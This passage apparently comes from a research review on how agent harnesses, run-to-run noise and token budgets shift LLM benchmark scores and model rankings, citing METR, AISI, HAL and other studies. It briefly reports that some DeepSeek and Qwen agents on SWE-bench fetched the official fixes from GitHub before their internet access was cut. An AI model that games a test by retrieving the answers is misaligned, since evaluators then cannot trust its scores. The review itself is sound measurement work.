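| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

These results do not show that the harnesses are equally good, since a true nine-point lead for the neutral harness with Opus would still fit the data. Arjmandi also selected the tasks by their results in the two developers' own systems. From an original 256 tasks, he kept all 24 that only one system solved, 28 that both solved and 28 that both failed. Tasks that only one system solved therefore make up 30% of the final set, compared with 9% of the original.

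The Opus average hides two differences in opposite directions. On the 61 tasks from codebases, Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points, but on the 19 contest tasks it led by 23.7. Weighted by the number of tasks, they almost cancel:

$$\tfrac{61}{80}(-9.0)+\tfrac{19}{80}(+23.7)\approx-1.2.$$

If this pattern is real, a company that mostly repairs existing code would want the neutral harness, but it would have concluded from the average that the choice did not matter. However, Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, having predicted in the plan only that any advantage would be concentrated in certain types of task. Randomly shuffling the labels "codebase" and "contest" produced a contrast this large only 0.3% of the time. Whether the pattern remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests depends on which tests one counts. The contest lead could be from 3 to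 45 points, and GPT-5.5 did not show the pattern because it solved every contest task in both harnesses.

The rule for grading timeouts mattered about as much as the harness. Each run had a 20-minute limit. Opus reached it in 32 of 160 runs in the neutral harness but only once in Anthropic's. Arjmandi graded whatever patch existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 passed. An early project document had said that a timeout would count as a failure. Under that rule, Opus would have scored about 43% in the neutral harness and over five points higher in Anthropic's.

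Arjmandi has also corrected the study. The August version called it pre-registered, but the plan existed only in the project's version history. That version also double-counted cached tokens, which made the neutral harness look far more expensive. In the September revision, a solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in the neutral harness with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. It is still uncertain which harness costs more with Opus, because some of its runs have no usage records.

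METR, which measures what AI agents can do, faces the same question because it normally tests models in its own harnesses. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in METR's version of ReAct. It also compares GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR harness in which copies of the model propose several actions and vote on them.

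METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. Claude Code and Codex were both designed for use with a person present, which hurt their performance. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

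The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's harness is "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex, and that such products account for much of the real-world progress in 2025. METR's comparison contradicts the claim about its harness, at least for the two models it tested on its own tasks. It does not show how much the products contributed to real-world progress, because their users can correct the agent as it works, and nobody does that in METR's tests.

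*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also reports similar overall results, for three models in three harness settings on 36 AI research tasks. The harness mostly affected how consistent a model was from run to run.

### How much changes when nothing changes

Run-to-run variation is a problem for all of these comparisons. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in the four harnesses supplied with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by 27 points. But each score came from 15 tasks run once each, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and two more passes or failures on a rerun would move a score by 13 points. The researchers describe the noise as similar in size to the differences between harnesses, and they found no significant effect in any of their tests.

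In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this noise and used it as a baseline for comparison. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. They also cut off the agents' internet access, because in most of the early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agents had fetched the official fix from GitHub.

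On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of the outcomes, or about six. Switching the harness typically changed 13% as well, while switching the model changed 26%. Most of these changes cancel out in the total, so success rates move less. On a set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

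Noise in a single comparison can look like a harness effect. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the three harnesses, which scored within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set. When they repeated the whole comparison, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap. With both runs combined, no pair of harnesses differed significantly.

Liu and Han did find a few large effects, all in particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points on the larger set, probably because it does not prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length, as Claude Code does. Replies that reached the limit ended 34 OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit improved the results, but the gain could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led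 mini-SWE-agent by 14 points and solved 27 of the 45 tasks in both of its runs.

The harness's effect on cost also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest without solving detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the costs differed by less than 10%. A harness with shorter prompts is not always cheaper. Mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, and Claude Code sends 16,600. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

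### Why the experiments disagree

A weak baseline explains part of the conflict. Lewis compared the modified harness with one that stops when its context window is full, whereas Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history automatically. METR used stronger baselines. Its preliminary tests had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it compared Claude Code with ReAct and Codex with Triframe.

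A harness can also look weak to a buyer because the evaluator connected it badly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

A simple harness can still perform well, though. The minimal mini-SWE-agent did about as well as Claude Code on average. Liu and Han also removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, then the command line, and then tried a year-old release. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal result on the hardest tasks. Lower scores seem to come from specific failings, such as a harness not letting the model finish a reply.

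The results of *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of physical-engineering tasks, fit this explanation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored between 38.4% and 43.2% in six harnesses but only 31.1% in OpenHands. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 26.0% and 28.2% in six harnesses but only 17.8% in Hermes. For each model, one bad pairing of model and harness accounts for most of the range. *PLE* ran every pairing three times, so a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain the low scores.

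Even polished harnesses can differ in their average scores. In *PatentAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on patent work, Claude Code averaged 30.3 across six models, while Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes averaged between 24.1 and 25.4. Claude Code led on five kinds of task, and its biggest leads over OpenClaw were in drafting patents and matching claims to evidence. Most of the evidence that harnesses have small effects comes from coding and may not carry over to work of this kind.

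A tight context window accounts for much of the gap Lewis found, since the gap shrinks in larger windows. A window of 20,480 tokens is very small by current standards. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone would fill four fifths of it. Running out of room seems to matter less in larger windows. Mini-SWE-agent does not shorten its history, and with Qwen3.8-27B it overflowed the window on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks, but the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too. A company should check whether its own runs fill the window. If they do, better context management could help more than a better model.

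Effects that cancel across tasks are harder to establish. Arjmandi's split is one possible example. In another, Vats and Golev found that OpenHands solved 69% of attempts at writing new programs, compared with 38% for the other two harnesses, although the overall rates were close. Only eight tasks involved writing new programs, however. Liu and Han tested whether a harness that alone solved a task in one run would win the same task again. With the two Qwen models, the same harness won both times on five tasks, and the advantage switched on seven. That is about what chance would produce, but twelve tasks from one kind of work cannot rule out a pattern like Arjmandi's. There is better evidence that effects cancel across models, since OpenCode was clearly behind with one model and clearly ahead with another.

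Small samples explain many of the null results. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true 13-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a five-point difference 80% of the time. The experiments by Vats and Golev and by Arjmandi could therefore easily have missed a five-point difference, which would matter to a company that runs thousands of tasks. But chance is a poor explanation for Lewis's 34 tasks gained and five lost, or for Opus's GAIA gap, whose interval stays above zero even when the failed runs count as wrong.

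### Do better models need less harness?

Many people expect harness effects to fade as models improve. A harness often makes up for a model's weaknesses, such as by adding a planning step for a model that acts without planning, or by catching errors the model would have missed. A better model should do more of this itself. If so, a company choosing among the strongest models can worry less about the harness, and evaluators can put more trust in results from a single harness.

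Before the GAIA experiment, Starace registered the prediction that the harness would matter less for more capable models. The Claude results on the easier questions fit this prediction. The largest gap between harnesses was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the most capable Claude model depended on the harness at least as much as the least capable one. A statistical model of all the results confirmed that harness effects differ between models, but not that they shrink with capability. Starace concludes that better models will not necessarily close the gap.

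The easier questions may have left less room for a difference, because Opus answered more than 80% of them correctly in every harness. On hard tasks, a capable model might gain more from a good harness, because it can follow a complicated plan or use a reviewer's objection. Haiku did worse with the planner-then-executor harness than with plain ReAct, so extra structure can hurt a weaker model.

The large gap for Opus is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, however, because it depends on ReAct, which had different tools. Between the two planning harnesses, which had the same tools, the gaps on the harder questions were 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as the prediction implies. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outscored Opus in two of the three harnesses, had a gap of 11 points in the same comparison. GAIA therefore offers some support for the idea that harness effects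 shrink as models within one family get stronger, but little support for a general rule.

Newer models also differ in how much the harness affects their results. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of Liu and Han's hardest tasks in every harness, and its scores in *PLE* varied by only about three points across seven harnesses. The much weaker Gemini 3.1 Pro varied by less than one point there, but it never scored above 14.2%, so a bad harness had little room to lower its score. Gemini 4 Argon's best score was three times as high, and its scores varied by 12 points across harnesses. However strong Argon is, a company considering it has good reason to test it in the company's own harness first.

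## Does the harness change which model comes out ahead?

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 676 Mac desktop tasks in 25 applications, with at most 50 steps per task. GPT-5.4 led by 19 points when both models worked only from screenshots, but Claude led by 13 points in OpenClaw, an open-source harness.

The tests used three harnesses. The simplest sends the model screenshots and lets it control the mouse and keyboard. AgentS3 splits the work among several agents. OpenClaw offers a command line, Apple's scripting language and a library of skills, which are ready-made instructions and tools for common jobs. The table shows success rates for the three strongest models.

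| Model | Screenshots only | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |

OpenClaw raised Claude's score by 34.5 points and GPT-5.4's by 2.3. Claude and Gemini both trailed GPT-5.4 with screenshots only, Gemini by 24 points, and both beat it in OpenClaw. Claude's reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The 676 tasks are four variants each of 169 originals, but even if we count only the originals, GPT-5.4's lead with screenshots and Claude's lead in OpenClaw both exceed two standard errors.

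Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's overall advantage mostly to its skills. Claude scored 89% in OpenClaw and 84% in AgentS3 on tasks that a skill covers, but it scored three points lower in OpenClaw than in AgentS3 on tasks without a skill. Five of the eight models that ran in all three harnesses also did worse on tasks without a skill in OpenClaw than with screenshots only.

The skills don't explain why Claude overtook GPT-5.4, because Claude also leads in AgentS3, which has no skills. Even on the tasks without a skill, GPT-5.4 leads by 29 points with screenshots only, while Claude leads by 12 in OpenClaw. A likelier cause is that Claude was bad at working from screenshots alone. It took 27 steps per task that way, twice as many as GPT-5.4, but only nine in OpenClaw. A company whose agent will have a command line would have picked the wrong model if it had relied on the screenshot test.

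A buyer might still have reason to choose GPT-5.4, which cost $0.40 per task in OpenClaw, while Claude cost $1.35. Each additional success that Claude achieved over GPT-5.4 cost about $7.30.

In Starace's GAIA experiment, the leading model on the harder questions also changed with the harness. GPT-5.5 led in ReAct, Claude Opus 4.7 in the planner-actor-rater harness and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the planner-then-executor harness. However, Opus loses its lead if its failed runs count as wrong answers.

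### Rankings of harnesses and rankings of models

One widely quoted result seems to show that the harness can completely change how models rank. *Fryday #8* (Korolev, 2026) describes a study of ten coding harnesses on SWE-bench Pro. Depending on the harness, GLM-5.2 solved between 23.2% and 52.4% of the tasks, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B-A4B solved between 15.2% and 36.0%. The correlation between the two models' rankings of the harnesses was −0.05, where 1 would mean that the rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. These figures come from an AI-generated summary of Korolev's article, so they deserve less weight than the other results here.

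The correlation compares the harnesses' order by score under one model with their order under the other, so it doesn't show that the harness can change the ranking of models, although the summary takes it as evidence of that. Suppose GLM-5.2 scored 40%, 45% and 50% in three harnesses, and Gemma scored 30%, 25% and 20] in the same three. The two orders would be exact opposites, with a correlation of −1, yet GLM-5.2 would win in every harness. With only ten harnesses, the estimate is also very imprecise, and true correlations from about −0.66 to 0.60 would fit it.

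*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports results for four models in four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Pi was the best harness for Kimi, DeepAgents for DeepSeek V4 Flash and OpenCode for MiniMax, while Pi and Codex tied for Qwen. With MiniMax, OpenCode beat DeepAgents by 18 points. DeepSeek had the highest average of the four models, and Qwen the lowest. Because the best harness varied by model, a company that has already chosen a model should be wary of a harness ranking made with another one. Such rankings are little help in judging whether it chose the right model.

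### How reliable is a ranking of models?

A single reversal shows that the harness can change which model wins, but measuring how often this happens requires results for many models in several harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. About 97% of the runs come from nine benchmarks on the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which has results for 54 models and 13 harnesses. The ranges below are for those nine benchmarks.

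Their method, generalizability theory, comes from research on testing people. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner, and some examiners favour certain styles of writing. The method estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each source. For agents, the model corresponds to the pupil, the task to the question and the harness to the examiner.

Each run either passes or fails. Hardy and colleagues convert the probability of a pass, $p$, into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and write the result as a sum. It contains the overall average, the difficulty of the task, the effects of the model and the harness, and a term for each pairing of these: model with task, harness with task, and model with harness. They then estimate how much each part varies. If every model attempts the same $n_T$ tasks in the same $n_H$ harnesses, the reliability of the resulting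 ranking is

$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_Tn_H}}.$$

The terms have these meanings:

- $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, which is what the evaluator wants to measure;
- $\sigma_{MT}^2$ is the variance from models being better at some tasks than others, and it averages out as tasks are added;
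- $\sigma_{MH}^2$ is the variance from models suiting some harnesses better than others (the pairing term $\gamma$), and it averages out only over more harnesses;
- $\sigma_e^2$ is everything else, including luck in individual runs.

$R$ is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects lasting differences between models. The formula omits the harness's general effect because it cancels in comparisons between models.

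Across the nine benchmarks, $R$ ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems, based on the same runs. How well a model and harness match is part of what a ranking of systems measures, but it is a source of error in a ranking of models. Someone who will deploy the exact system on the leaderboard for similar tasks can therefore rely on the order much more than someone who will put the model in a different harness.

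**More tasks.** The usual remedy for an unreliable test is to make it longer. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise $R$ by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. The formula explains why. As $n_T$ grows, the second and fourth terms in the denominator disappear, but the third does not:

$$R_{\max}=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MH}^2/n_H}.$$

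If lasting differences between models and differences in how well they suit the harness have equal variance, $R$ cannot exceed one half with one harness, no matter how many tasks the evaluator adds. A second harness raises the limit to two thirds. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, unlimited tasks would raise $R$ only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the variance from model-harness pairings would still be about 5.5 times the variance between models.

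**Agreement between harnesses.** Hardy and colleagues also estimate how strongly the scores from two harnesses would correlate if the same models attempted the same tasks in both. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard.

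The intervals are wide because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and many models ran in only one of them. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses. The USACO estimate of the pairing term therefore depends heavily on the assumptions in Hardy and colleagues' statistical model. The low figure for Online-Mind2Web has better support because ten of its 13 models ran in both harnesses, but two harnesses are still a very small sample for predicting results in a third.

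$R$ also depends on which models are in the comparison. A benchmark that includes very weak and very strong models has a large $\sigma_M^2$ and thus a high $R$, even if it cannot separate the top three. A company usually compares a few models of similar quality, so $R$ for its comparison may be lower than the value published for the whole field.

Absolute scores, which also include the general effect of the harness, were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

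### The risk of picking the wrong model

A reliability of 0.148 sounds bad. If scores follow a normal distribution, a short calculation converts it into the rate at which an evaluator would choose wrongly.

The correlation between a model's measured score and its lasting quality is $\sqrt R$. For two models drawn at random, the measured difference and the lasting difference have the same correlation. The chance that they have opposite signs, so that the evaluator puts the models in the wrong order, is

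$$P(\text{wrong order})=\frac{\arccos\sqrt R}{\pi}.$$

At $R=0$ this is 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and at $R=1$ it is zero.

A similar calculation gives the expected loss from choosing the top scorer on a longer list. The attainable gain is the expected advantage of the truly best model over an average one. On average, the top scorer delivers a fraction $\sqrt R$ of that gain, so the evaluator loses $1-\sqrt R$ of it, however many models are on the list.

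| Ranking | $R$ | Chance of wrong order | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, least reliable benchmark | 0.148 | 37% | 62% |
| Models, most reliable benchmark | 0.841 | 13% | 8% |
| Systems, least reliable benchmark | 0.935 | 8% | 3% |
| Systems, most reliable benchmark | 0.994 | 2% | under 1% |

If the best model on a list would succeed ten percentage points more often than the average one, picking the top scorer would gain about four of those points on the least reliable benchmark and about nine on the most reliable. These gains are approximate because Hardy and colleagues estimate $R$ on the log-odds scale.

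These figures are averages over random pairs of models, many of which are far apart and easy to rank. Mistakes are more common between close competitors, although each mistake matters less.

The table also defines the better model as the one that does better on average across harnesses, but a company cares about the one harness it will use. The correlation between harnesses, $\rho$, is more useful for that case. Two harnesses rank a random pair of models in opposite orders with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. This is 45% on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 30% to 50%) and 18% on CORE-Bench Hard (10% to 28%). So for web browsing, a company might learn almost nothing from one harness about how models would rank in another.

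Models can still have a lasting order. When Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks, the projected reliability of a model ranking rose from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for the same number of tasks spread across all nine. In the table's terms, the chance of a wrong order falls from 27% to 17%. Spreading the tasks averages out each model's advantage on particular benchmarks but not, by itself, its advantage in particular harnesses.

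They also compared their pooled estimates with rankings from four benchmarks that they left out of the analysis. Rank agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, averaged 0.79, which means the two rankings put about 89% of model pairs in the same order if there are no ties. A plain average of HAL scores reached only 0.46, or about 73% of pairs. The size of the improvement is uncertain because three of the four outside benchmarks had only six or seven models in common with HAL. On the fourth, SWE-bench Verified, with 20 models, agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.77.

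### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that on long tasks, performance among models of similar ability often varies more with the harness than with the model. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis.

Zhang and colleagues base their theoretical argument on control engineering. A model receives all its information through the harness, so it can correct a mistake only if the harness returns evidence of the mistake in time. They conclude that recovery from errors is a property of the harness, and that a better model cannot make up for missing feedback.

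This is convincing for a harness that hides errors or loses the record of earlier steps. It is less convincing for an ordinary coding agent, which can run the tests itself and read the output. Mini-SWE-agent provides little beyond that, yet it roughly matched Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests. Once a harness returns enough information, a stronger model may well recover from more of its mistakes.

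Zhang and colleagues also tested the thesis in a controlled experiment. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each, with a limit of 50 steps.

The minimal harness keeps the whole history, returns raw error messages, and does not retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The improved harness compresses the history, retries failed tool calls and returns clearer error messages. The full harness adds a check after every step, detects repeated actions and can roll the work back to an earlier state.

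| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | **65.5%** |
| GPT-5.4 | **55.0%** | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | **59.0%** | 60.5% |

Each model leads in one of the three harnesses, so an evaluator who tested in one harness and deployed in another would always pick the wrong model and lose between 0.5 and 5 points. Deploying in the minimal harness instead of the full one would lower the score more, by between 8.5 and 13 points.

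Zhang and colleagues report that variance across harnesses for a fixed model averages 18.5 squared points, compared with 2.4 for variance across models in a fixed harness, a ratio of 7.8. They present this ratio as support for the thesis but do not claim that it holds everywhere.

Most of that ratio has no bearing on which model leads. In the notation of the first section, the general effect of the harness ($\beta_h$) has a variance of 16.7 squared points in this experiment, the general effect of the model ($\alpha_m$) 0.6, and the pairing term ($\gamma_{mh}$) 1.8. Nine tenths of the variance across harnesses therefore comes from shifts in score that all three models share. The variance of the pairing term is still three times that of the model's general effect. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a later comparison on medical tasks, uses the same two variances but reports the pairing term separately,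 which keeps it distinct from the shared effect of the harness.

Part of the pairing term is probably noise. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, each of two models in two harnesses. Three of the six depend on gaps of half a point, which is one run in 200, and in the first of the two rounds those gaps were zero. The other three reversals appeared in both rounds, but both rounds used the same 100 tasks, and no gap between models in the table exceeds five points. If two models get different results on a quarter of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about five points.

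Scores also varied unusually little between rounds, staying within one point in all nine cells. By contrast, Liu and Han cite ten reruns of one model in one harness on SWE-bench Verified whose scores spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Random variation between runs seems to have had little effect on the experiment's results, but the models might still rank differently on other tasks.

Some of the imbalance between the variances comes from the choice of models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues selected the three models because they had nearly identical scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and designed the harnesses to differ a lot. Without the minimal harness, the ratio between the variances falls from 7.8 to about 3.3.

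A more basic problem is deciding which models are comparable. If "comparable" means having similar benchmark scores, the variance between models will be small almost by definition, which makes the thesis hard to refute. Zhang and colleagues concede that their definition is informal and that the leaderboard scores it relies on also depend on harnesses.

Zhang and colleagues also collect large harness effects from published leaderboard results. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks, HAL ran models in both SWE-agent, a harness made for fixing software, and HAL Generalist, a harness designed to run many different benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL Generalist. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in HAL Generalist.

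The specialised harness beat the general one, as expected, but the comparison does not show that two good coding harnesses would differ by 34 points. The harness also did not affect the choice between these two models, because Sonnet led by 22 points in both harnesses. These real results show the same pattern as the second invented table in the first section, a large harness effect with no interaction. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped by almost 48 points, so it lost ground to the others.

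On the company Morph's leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score, and it gained another 9.5 points in Claude Code, reaching 55.4%. Changing the harness therefore made a bigger difference for Opus than changing the model did within the standard harness. The comparison didn't test the other five models in an equally good harness, but if they had gained as much as Opus, Opus would still lead.

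Morph also credits a search tool called WarpGrep with raising scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points and putting MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. If every model gains between 2.1 and 2.2 points, the tool can change the gap between two models by at most 0.1 points, which does not support Zhang and colleagues' view that this is a visible interaction between model and harness. Either the two models were practically tied, or the comparison gives the tool to MiniMax and not to Claude. Morph may also sell WarpGrep, which would give it a commercial interest in the result.

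Another item on their list is a score of 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 from an automatically optimised harness, listed without a baseline. The score comes from *Meta-Harness* (2026), where the closest comparison is a good existing harness, built by hand, that reached 74.7% with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of 1.7 points.

Most items on the list compare one model in two harnesses, so they cannot show a change in how models rank.

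The public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard has many submissions that combine the same models with different harnesses. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effects of model and harness, and reports that picking the best harness helps about as much as picking the best model. It also finds that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, examined the same leaderboard and found large differences between harnesses for a given model, but also that agents still need a strong model.

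Each team that submits to the leaderboard decides which models to try and how much work to put into its harness, so the submissions are not a controlled experiment. Some of the difference may also come from time limits. In *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the benchmark, switching from Codex to Terminus-2 with the same OpenAI model lowered the score by up to 29.9 points on a corrected version of the tasks, but a larger budget per task closed the gap.

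In their pooled analysis, Hardy and colleagues estimated a probability of about 50% that models vary more than harnesses, so the data cannot settle which matters more overall. They did find signs that the harness strongly influences *which* tasks an agent solves. They estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depended more on the task's match with the harness than on its match with the model.

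In Liu and Han's results, by contrast, switching the model changed twice as many outcomes on the hardest tasks as switching the harness did. The findings may differ because HAL pairs a general harness with specialised ones, while Liu and Han compared three harnesses that were all made for coding.

At the other extreme, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined 16 combinations of model and harness on 54 benchmarks and looked for the few underlying dimensions that best reproduce the table of scores. The first dimension accounts for 67.1% of the variation and the second for 10.1%. The paper interprets the first as general model capability and the second as the harness. But the eight models it tested with a common harness ranged from weak to strong, so differences in model capability would account for much of the variation.

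The estimates disagree largely because the researchers compared different sets of models and harnesses. The model matters more when the models differ widely in strength and the harnesses are all competent, while the harness matters more when the models are close in strength and the harnesses range from minimal to elaborate. The models on a company's shortlist of frontier models are closer to the second case, but the company can limit the differences among its harnesses by rejecting bad ones.

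The size of the pairing term in points is therefore the most useful quantity for a shortlist. *ShellBench* (2026) estimates it for eleven models in five harnesses on everyday tasks. It subtracts each model's average across the harnesses from its score in each harness. The standard deviation of these differences across models was 1.4 points in OpenClaw, 4.7 in Claude Code, and between 2.3 and 3.1 in the other three harnesses. In Claude Code, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2%, 8.2 points below its own average, and Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1%, 9.2 points below its own.

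In a comparison of two models, both contribute this kind of variation. If their contributions are independent, the gap between the models has a standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times as large as a single model's, which is about 2.0 points in OpenClaw and 6.6 in Claude Code. The pairing of model and harness alone could therefore easily produce a six-point lead in Claude Code, but would be unlikely to produce one in OpenClaw.

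## How does the budget change the choice?

Two evaluators can run the same model in the same harness on the same tasks and publish different scores because one allowed longer runs. A published score is one point on the curve of success rate $S(m,h,b)$ against budget $b$. A buyer who sees only that point cannot tell whether spending another dollar per task would raise the success rate by ten percentage points or not at all.

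The curves of two models can also cross. The example below uses invented numbers for two models in the same harness. The average cost stays below the cap because many runs finish early.

| Cap per task | Model A: success | Model A: average cost | Model B: success | Model B: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 48% | $0.60 | 36% | $0.80 |
| $4 | 55% | $1.70 | 54% | $2.40 |
| $16 | 58% | $5.00 | 70% | $5.50 |

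A leads by 12 points with the lowest cap and trails by 12 with the highest. An evaluator who tests only with the middle cap would see a practical tie and recommend A, which is cheaper. Whether that is right depends on the value of a completed task, $v$. A with the middle cap and B with the highest cap are worth, in dollars per task,

$$0.55v-1.70\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.70v-5.50.$$

B is the better choice when $v$ exceeds 3.80/0.15, or about 25 dollars. The evaluator's advice is therefore right for a company that sorts emails but wrong for one that repairs software, even though both companies see the same correct score.

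### What larger budgets bought in AISI's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute measured such curves for six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Every model had the same ReAct-style harness and between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. The harness summarised older messages when the context passed 130,000 tokens. Models could revise and resubmit their answers. In half of the runs the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed receipt.

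To draw the curves, the researchers recorded the token count $\kappa_i$ at which run $i$ first reached its best score $s_i$. The score at a budget of $t$ tokens is then

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf 1(\kappa_i\le t),$$

where $N$ is now the number of runs and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. A run that solved its task after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 2 million and as a success at 4 million.

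AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro. This is probably a relative increase, not 25 percentage points. The post also reports a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, which is close to the relative gain of 23% in the paper's average on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. That average rose by 11.7 points to 62.5% over the same range. If the software figure is also relative, the software scores rose by about 13 points.

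However, scores on public leaderboards already included most of those 13 points. McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens published evaluations usually allow and measured the gain from allowing more.

| Benchmark | Usual published budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
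| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

For the two software benchmarks, the gain is measured from the upper end of the usual budget range. An evaluator at the lower end would miss a much larger gain, which is why the 25% and the 1.3 points can both be true. The post's remark that Terminal-Bench scores keep rising at ten times the usual budget is also relative to the lower end.

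HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against rubrics written by physicians, levelled off within its usual budget for all six models. AISI suggests that more computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. That fits most of the table, but scores also rose a lot on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools. Part of that gain came from the harness, which flagged wrong answers to the model. Scores rose by 15.5 points with that feedback and by 8.3 without it.

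These curves somewhat overstate success in everyday use, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the no-feedback runs on a single submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro.

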